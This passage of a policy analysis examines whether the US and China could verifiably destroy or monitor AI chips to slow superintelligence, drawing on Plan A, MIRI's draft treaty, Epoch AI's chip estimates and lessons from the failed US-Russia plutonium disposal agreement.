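| 90% | 10% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 28% |
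| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 20.8% |

Greenblatt and his critic could therefore both be right. An error of 5 percent hardly matters if each side destroys a tenth or half of its chips. But if each side must destroy 99 percent, one that hid 5 percent would keep six times as many chips as the deal allowed.

Overestimating a rival's chips causes a different problem. If a country has 100 chips and its rival believes it has 105, the rival will expect to see 94.5 destroyed. An honest government would then be left with 5.5 chips instead of 10, unless it could prove that the missing five never existed, which is much harder than shredding chips in front of an inspector.

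### The value of old chips

Another reader suggested studying the nuclear arms treaties START and New START. Someone else objected to the comparison, arguing that warheads beyond what a country needs for deterrence add nothing to its economy, apart from any uranium it can turn into reactor fuel. Even very old GPUs, by contrast, can do useful civilian work, so destroying them does permanent economic harm.

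The objection is about cost, which affects who would agree to the deal but doesn't weaken Greenblatt's claim that destruction is easy to verify. Surplus warheads belong to governments, whereas private companies own most AI chips, at least in the United States, and would lobby against losing them or demand compensation. Destroying the oldest chips first would reduce the cost but also remove the least computing capacity.

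### Plan A and destruction as a penalty

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit that became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group had a new proposal to slow AI down so that the world is ready for superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The group's *AI 2040* announcement describes the proposal, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the Plan A scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

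Plan A would begin by locating existing chips and opening them to inspection, not by destroying them. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, the two countries would trace most chips to giant data centers, which are hard to hide, and find the rest through chip companies' customer records. They would then move nearly all the chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could inspect. Alexander thinks the equipment for monitoring these sites would take one or two years to get ready.

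The group wants to keep the economic benefits of AI, which helps explain why it would keep the chips. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Under Plan A, the world's computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, while the two governments held back software improvements.

Destruction is the penalty for breaking the deal. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, explains how this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" would work. The United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If China detected an American violation, it would destroy the American data centers and stop sending the messages, and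 the United States could do the same if it detected a Chinese violation.

Each country would also keep enough chips in "cold storage", beyond the other's reach, to match the computing capacity it had before the deal. Even if both sides carried out the threat in full, each would still have about as much capacity as when it signed. Plan A therefore contains no agreed reduction in existing chips and puts only later growth at risk.

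### Would either side carry out the threat?

Forethought doubts that the threat would be credible. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects the other to retaliate. The same logic would discourage China from destroying American data centers, because it would then lose its own. China would face a certain and enormous economic loss, and the United States might already have copied its best AI system somewhere safe.

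The loss would also extend well beyond data centers. A country that kept its chip factories could quickly rebuild, so the rival would have to destroy those too, along with any robots that could build new factories. By the 2030s in the scenario, these targets would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against carrying out the threat.

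Timing is another difficulty. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing capacity makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. On that estimate, the hundredfold growth by 2033 would make it 25 times as fast, so improvement that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. A government that spent several days deciding whether to respond might be too late. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval, which would remove the delay but create an obvious new danger.

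The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different objection, that Plan A gives the two countries no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, and asks whether the plan amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way.

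In a later comment, the essay's author adds that a country might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on GPUs than America's, China could gain by crippling both economies. Governments would also have no clear evidence of a violation. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous advance in AI might be apparent only to experts, who might disagree about it. Greenblatt's suggestion has a milder version of this problem, because the two countries would have to agree that AI had reached the level at which they start destroying chips.

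One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought that openness about research and the threat of destruction would together still be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments would be reluctant to sign.

The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter option, Plan S, in which governments would try to delay superintelligence for decades. One of the authors said that it "might even be better than Plan A". In the same discussion, a commenter proposed a variant that relies on heavily restricting the supply of computing capacity while letting software research continue. He thought this could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

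### The draft treaty from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with much tighter limits on AI development, but it too would keep existing chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

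The draft would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, which is fewer than developers used for several systems already available in 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing chips and gather them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would look for chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers.

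Some other proposals would monitor only new chips, on the reasoning that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary declarations, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, engineers would develop tamper-resistant devices that distinguish training new AI systems from running existing ones, so that inspectors could allow more kinds of work with fewer visits. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors cannot establish what some of the hardware is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch it off and let inspectors continuously confirm that it stays off. Because the chips would be in a few large facilities, an operator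 could cut the power to thousands of them from a single point.

Like destroying chips, switching them off under inspection is simple to verify, because inspectors need only confirm that the chips are idle. The owner can also use them again if the two sides later agree on a better way to monitor them. But a government that expels the inspectors can turn the chips back on the same day.

A treaty that lets owners keep their chips also needs a rule for chips they declare broken or obsolete. Otherwise an owner could write off working chips and move them somewhere inspectors don't go. The safest rule would be to count every chip as working until an inspector has confirmed its destruction. Even a treaty based on monitoring would therefore need a procedure for certifying destruction, which the two countries could later use for larger cuts to their chip stocks.

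### How many chips there are, and who has them

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced most of them to the companies that own them. The percentages in the table are calculated from these figures.

| | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All advanced AI chips | 20.2 million | 100% |
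| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, but not to a company | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Housed at facilities that Epoch has identified (any owner) | About 3 million | 15% |

Chips are much easier to trace to an owner than to a location. Epoch looked only for large facilities it could confirm from public sources, so governments should be able to locate far more than 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to an owner, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 percent of the total, the same as the undercount in the earlier example.

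Plan A's supporters are more optimistic. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99 percent of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that owners could declare. Both figures come from the same project, so they don't confirm each other. They also depend on cooperation and intelligence work that nobody has tried on this scale.

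Even 1.5 percent of the present stock would be about 300,000 chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using its hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but that calculation is for a plan in which the legal stock keeps growing. Destroying legal chips makes hidden ones more valuable. If both countries destroyed 90 percent of their declared chips, the hidden chips would equal about 15 percent of the remaining legal stock.

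Hidden chips are easier to find in large groups. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching such images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

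These limits assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They based the lower figure on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The two countries would also need different levels of accuracy in counting each other's chips. According to Forethought, Plan A assumes that before the deal the United States has 80 percent of the world's computing capacity and China has 8 percent. Five percent of the American stock would then equal half of China's. If the United States hid that 5 percent and both countries cut their declared stocks by 90 percent, the hidden chips would have about five times the capacity of China's remaining legal stock. A 5 percent undercount of China's chips would worry the United States much less.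 Greenblatt's margin of error might therefore be acceptable to the United States but not to China.

### What would be left if a deal collapsed

Apart from easy verification, the main argument for destruction is that its effects would outlast a deal. Alexander expects any agreement between the two countries to be fragile. He notes that Russia suspended New START in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a monitoring agreement collapsed, both countries would still have all their chips and could return to the race at once.

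Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their draft. They write that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country that wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries much more time to intervene. They still chose to keep the chips because they wanted people to go on using today's AI systems and thought governments would find that easier to accept. They are optimistic that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

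Destroying chips would delay AI development much less if the factories stayed open, and better software would shorten the delay further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about two years after a 90 percent cut, the remaining tenth of the chips could train the systems that the whole stock can train now. The real delay might be longer, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. MIRI's draft would restrict the research itself, but governments would find it much harder to verify that restriction than the destruction of chips.

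Delay also makes destruction harder to agree on. Forethought would rather stop the growth in computing capacity early than try to get rid of data centers after they are built, because people will be "very reluctant" to destroy something so valuable. If that is right, Greenblatt's plan to wait until AI reaches a certain level of capability would give governments better evidence of danger, but by then the chips would be worth far more to their owners.

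### US–China talks in late 2026

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The two governments have since begun to discuss AI at the highest level. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. China's statement used a more neutral name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

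A channel for reporting incidents is much less ambitious than an agreement to count chips, and an agreement to destroy them would be more ambitious still. Trump has also shown little interest in limits. Four days after the announcement, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

China's interest in a deal is uncertain too. The AI Futures Project expects China to agree because it would otherwise fall further behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and questions whether China sees itself as losing, given its strength in batteries, robots and electricity supply. The AI Futures Project replied that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China catches up, the United States might want one more than China does.

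The dialogue could still help a chip deal if officials used it to exchange counts of each country's chips. Greenblatt thought governments should start working on those counts now, and the reader who doubted his 5 percent figure agreed that tracking the supply was important. The longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to trace retroactively.

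## Which causes of the plutonium failure would threaten a chip deal

The plutonium agreement suffered from slow and costly disposal, a change of method without Russia's consent, unfinished inspection procedures, quarrels over NATO and sanctions, and finally other uses for the surplus plutonium. Only some of these problems would threaten a deal in which the United States and China destroyed AI chips. No published work appears to make the comparison, so this section infers what carries over from the two cases themselves.

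### Quick to destroy, expensive to lose

Disposing of the plutonium at the PMDA's minimum rate would have taken 26 years, and neither country could begin without special plants. Crushing a chip takes seconds, so ten machines that each crushed one every ten seconds would destroy ten million AI chips, about half of all those sold by late 2025, in less than four months. Removing the chips from their servers in front of inspectors would probably take longer than crushing them.

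Inspectors would also want to see the memory destroyed, because an owner would have a reason to salvage it. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, high-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and a shortage of it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

Slow processing is the cause least likely to carry over to chips, but slow negotiation could do more harm than it did with plutonium. The two governments took almost ten years to get from signing the PMDA to the 2010 protocol, and the amount of plutonium to be disposed of stayed at 68 tonnes. The world's AI computing capacity has recently been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, it would be sixteen times as large at the end of a three-year negotiation as at the start.

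Cost is a bigger problem for chips than for plutonium. Utilities did not want the plutonium, and the expense was in getting rid of it. Chips are cheap to destroy, but their owners would lose something they could use or sell. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the capacity sold by the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents. That would have cost $680 billion at the H100's launch price of $34,000, though the chips alone cost less because newer ones provide more computation per dollar.

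About 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Half of the American share would therefore have cost up to $245 billion, about five times the Energy Department's 2018 estimate for the whole MOX program.

Old chips have also kept their value better than expected. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most observers thought until late 2025 that H100 rents would fall sharply as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Financial analysts criticized companies that spread the cost of their chips over six years. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU instead rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Barkr, a vendor with an interest in the market, calculated that used GPUs of the same model cost 18 percent more in March 2026 than in July 2024. Reliable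 resale data are scarce, though, and IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that its figures are not a record of completed sales.

These prices could still collapse. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that an old chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than it can earn. A deal would be cheapest during such a slump, but governments are most likely to want one when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when chips are likely to be most valuable.

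Owners would offer their oldest chips first, but those would be enough only for a small cut in computing capacity. If capacity doubles every nine months, chips more than two years old provide about 16 percent of it, and chips less than nine months old provide half. A country that destroyed 90 percent of its capacity, oldest first, would keep only the chips it had received in the previous six weeks.

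### Private owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Destruction would be easier to organize because the US government would have to deal with only a few owners. But those owners could lobby much harder than South Carolina did for the MOX plant, and they could probably claim compensation under the US Constitution.

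If Congress had to vote on that compensation every year, it could underfund a chip deal as it did the MOX plant. Setting aside the full amount before the first chip was destroyed would avoid this.

Who owns the chips also affects how much a deal would slow AI. Most developers of leading AI systems do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing capacity together probably used less than half of the world's total. If governments destroyed half of all chips, those developers could outbid other customers for the rest and might lose very little capacity. To slow them, the two countries would need to destroy a much larger share of chips or limit how much capacity each developer could rent.

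### Changing the method

The PMDA required written consent for a new disposal method but set no deadline for an answer. A chip deal could easily repeat the mistake. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which would keep chips under monitoring, a council initially made up of the United States and China would decide by consensus, so either country could veto changes to the technical rules. The head of the treaty's technical body could change certain limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. This emergency power would help with a sudden security problem, but it would not help a government that wanted a cheaper way to meet its obligations.

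In a chip deal, the pressure to change methods would come from owners who wanted to keep their chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a tamper-resistant processor that would work alongside an AI chip and control what the chip could do. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

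If such a device became available halfway through a destruction program, American companies would ask why they had to shred chips they could lock instead. Washington might present locking as an improvement, much as it presented dilution, and China would have to decide whether a locked chip was as good as a destroyed one.

Negotiators could avoid part of this dispute by specifying a result, such as a chip and memory that nobody can repair, and letting each country choose how to achieve it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members a similar choice. A country that wanted to leave chips usable would still need the other country's consent. The deal could set a deadline for responding to such a request and require both countries to keep destroying chips in the meantime.

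### Switched-off chips and diluted plutonium

Some proposals would switch chips off under inspection instead of destroying them. Putin objected that the owner of diluted plutonium could recover it. That objection is stronger for switched-off chips, because restarting an idle data center requires no mining or chemical separation. Removing the chips and storing them far from their servers and power supplies would delay a restart by perhaps weeks or months.

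Stored chips would become less useful with time, unlike stored plutonium, which stays useful over any timescale that matters to governments. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier AI model trained on it. The energy efficiency of leading chips also doubles about every 2.7 years. Nvidia's recent GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, according to Epoch AI. A chip that spent four years in storage would probably be of little use for training the most advanced systems.

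Storing chips until they become obsolete works only if factories keep producing better ones. If the deal also stopped production, the stored chips would remain the best available, and the first country to leave would have a valuable reserve. Continued production would make the stored chips less threatening, but it would also increase the total computing capacity that the two governments are trying to limit.

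Storage also gives owners time to change their minds, as the United States did about some of its surplus plutonium. A chip deal that began by switching chips off and scheduled their destruction for later could stop at the first stage.

### Unfinished verification

Governments signed the PMDA before its inspection methods were ready, and they could do the same with an agreement to monitor how chips are used. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. But they found that physical access could often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras.

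Destruction mostly needs this simpler kind of inspection. It also avoids most of the secrecy problem that complicated the plutonium checks, because a crushed chip reveals little about what its owner used it for. Military data centers would be harder to inspect, since governments may want to hide even the sites' locations.

The starting count is the weak point, and smuggling makes it harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports some evidence of smuggling in trade records: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese owners would be reluctant to declare chips that reached them in violation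 of American law, so a deal would probably need an amnesty.

Inspectors could miss legally bought chips too. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. The other 4 to 8 million would not yet have been drawing power, so inspectors could not have found them from electricity records or satellite images of cooling equipment.

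### Taiwan and export controls

Russia suspended the PMDA largely because of disputes unrelated to plutonium, but the United States and China already disagree about AI chips. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to cover the H20 chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and loosened them somewhat later that year. China could reasonably demand an end to these controls as part of any deal, because otherwise the United States could replace its destroyed chips much more easily than China could.

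Taiwan is a greater danger. One company there, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production of new chips because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the manufacturing equipment. But those companies are mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so Washington and Beijing could not stop production without help from others. A crisis over Taiwan could end the deal and cut off the supply of new chips at the same time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so China would have more to fear from such a crisis.

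Finishing a deal quickly is the best protection against unrelated disputes, as Russia's uranium sale showed. A chip deal completed in a few months would leave little time for a crisis to interrupt it.

### A market for surplus chips

The United States began offering its surplus plutonium to reactor companies three decades after declaring it surplus, but surplus chips would have buyers from the first day, and those buyers may pay a great deal. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic also rented part of a second site and would pay up to $15 billion a year for both, almost as much as OpenAI spent on computing in 2025.

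Destroying chips would strengthen this temptation, because customers would pay more for those that remained, including any that an owner had hidden. Companies might also sell chips to buyers in other countries before the deal took effect. The two governments would therefore need to freeze exports and transfers early, preferably before they announced how many chips each had to destroy. Of the causes of the plutonium failure, commercial demand for the surplus is the most likely to be worse for chips.

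### How soon new chips would replace the old

Both countries have closed their plutonium production reactors, so disposal would have reduced their stocks for good. Chip factories are still running. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every *T* months. Without a deal, it would grow to 2^(*t*/*T*) times its starting level after *t* months. If the country destroys a fraction *f* of its stock at the start and production continues unchanged, it returns to its old level when

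2^(*t*/*T*) − *f* = 1, which gives *t* = *T* × log₂(1 + *f*).

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity chipmakers sell each quarter is doubling every nine months. With steady growth, the total stock also doubles every nine months. In 2025 the stock grew faster and tripled, which gives a doubling time *T* of about 7.6 months.

The table uses both values. Its last two columns assume that the deal limits production and that the stock was doubling every nine months before the deal, which means factories were adding about 7.7 percent to the stock each month.

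| Share destroyed | Months to recover, *T* = 7.6 | Months to recover, *T* = 9 | Production frozen at its current rate | Production cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 65 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 117 |
| 100% | 7.6 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 130 |

Even a country that destroyed every chip would rebuild its old stock in one doubling period. The delay compared with having no deal also shrinks over time. With a *T* of nine months, a country that destroyed 90 percent of its stock would be about six months behind its original path after a year and two months behind after two years. Limits on production therefore matter more than the size of the cut. The last column understates their effect, because old chips would wear out as new ones were made. If chips lasted six years, a country limited to a tenth of its current production would level off at about 55 percent of its old stock.

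Recovery could be faster or slower than the formula predicts. Destroying old chips would free electricity and data center space for new ones, but owners would also lose income they would otherwise spend on new chips. Growth could also slow for other reasons. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If the doubling time rose to 18 months, recovery from a 90 percent cut would take almost 17 months.

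The two countries may also recover at different speeds. If American capacity doubled every nine months and Chinese capacity every 18, China would take twice as long to recover from the same percentage cut. China would then want a smaller cut, access to foreign chips or strict limits on American production.

Fast replacement does make a deal less risky to join, because a country that destroyed its chips and then found that its rival had cheated could rebuild within months, as long as its suppliers were still working. But the same factories would let a cheater recover just as quickly.

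### Taking turns

Since neither country would want to destroy its full share first and hope that the other followed, they could divide the work into *N* equal rounds. In each round, the first country destroys *D*/*N*, where *D* is the total amount it has agreed to destroy. Once inspectors confirm this, the second country must destroy the same fraction of its own share before the next round begins. If the second country stops at any point, the first is ahead by at most one round, or *D*/*N*.

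If each country cut its chip stock by 50 percent in ten equal rounds, the country that went first would risk 5 percent of its original stock at a time. Plutonium disposal was hard to split into rounds because each country needed an expensive plant before it could dispose of the first tonne.

When each round destroys the same number of chips, the later rounds of a deep cut are riskier. Suppose two countries with equal stocks each destroy 90 percent of their chips in ten such rounds. Before the last round, each has 19 percent of its original chips. If the first country then goes down to 10 percent and the second stops at 19, the second has nearly twice as many chips. If they instead destroyed the same fraction of their remaining chips in every round, about 21 percent, the second country's lead would never exceed 26 percent, but the first round would account for 23 percent of the total destruction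 instead of 10. Adding more rounds reduces both the possible lead and the share destroyed in the first round.

The United States could go first without losing its lead because it has so many more chips. It has 72 percent of the world's capacity, and China has 10 percent. In a 50 percent cut, the United States would destroy 3.6 percent of the world total in each round. If China then refused to take its turn in the first round, the United States would still have almost seven times as much capacity as China.

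The rounds would have to be short unless the deal also limited production. If a 50 percent cut were spread over ten monthly rounds, each round would remove 5 percent of the original stock, while factories would add about 8 percent in the first month and more in later months. The country would finish with 166 percent of its original capacity. With ten weekly rounds, it would finish with about 69 percent.

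Taking turns destroying chips cannot stop a government from leaving over an unrelated dispute, but it limits how much of the agreed destruction leaving would prevent. If the deal ended after six of ten rounds, both countries would already have destroyed 60% of their agreed shares.

### Would higher stakes help?

The weaknesses in the PMDA's rules on consent, funding and inspection did not depend on the stakes, so negotiators could repeat them in a far more important deal on chips. But the PMDA is a single agreement about material neither side needed, and we can't use it to estimate how likely a chip deal is to fail. It is also poor evidence about cheating, because neither country could gain much by cheating on surplus plutonium.

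Higher stakes could make a chip deal either firmer or weaker. Suppose a government gains *B* if the deal continues and *G* if it breaks the deal, and suffers political damage *C* from staying in. It stays as long as *B* is greater than *G* + *C*. For Russia in 2016, *B* and *G* were both small, so the political damage from staying in an agreement with a country that had imposed sanctions on it was enough to outweigh the benefit.

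Leaders who feared an uncontrolled AI race would value a chip deal more than either country valued the PMDA, and might overlook quarrels like those that ended the plutonium agreement. Russia's longer adherence to New START, which it valued more than the PMDA, gives some support to this. But a country that secretly kept chips could gain a decisive lead in AI, whereas secretly keeping a few tonnes of plutonium would have made almost no difference to Russia. Political opposition would be stronger too, because powerful companies would lose property worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

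Accurate counts, short rounds and limits on production would all reduce the gain from cheating. The value of the deal would depend more on what leaders believed about AI, and those beliefs could change quickly. A serious accident might convince both governments that they needed the deal, while a technical breakthrough might convince one that it could win without it. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles they still valued under the INF Treaty, but unlike AI chips, those missiles were not owned by private companies or rented out for billions of dollars a year.
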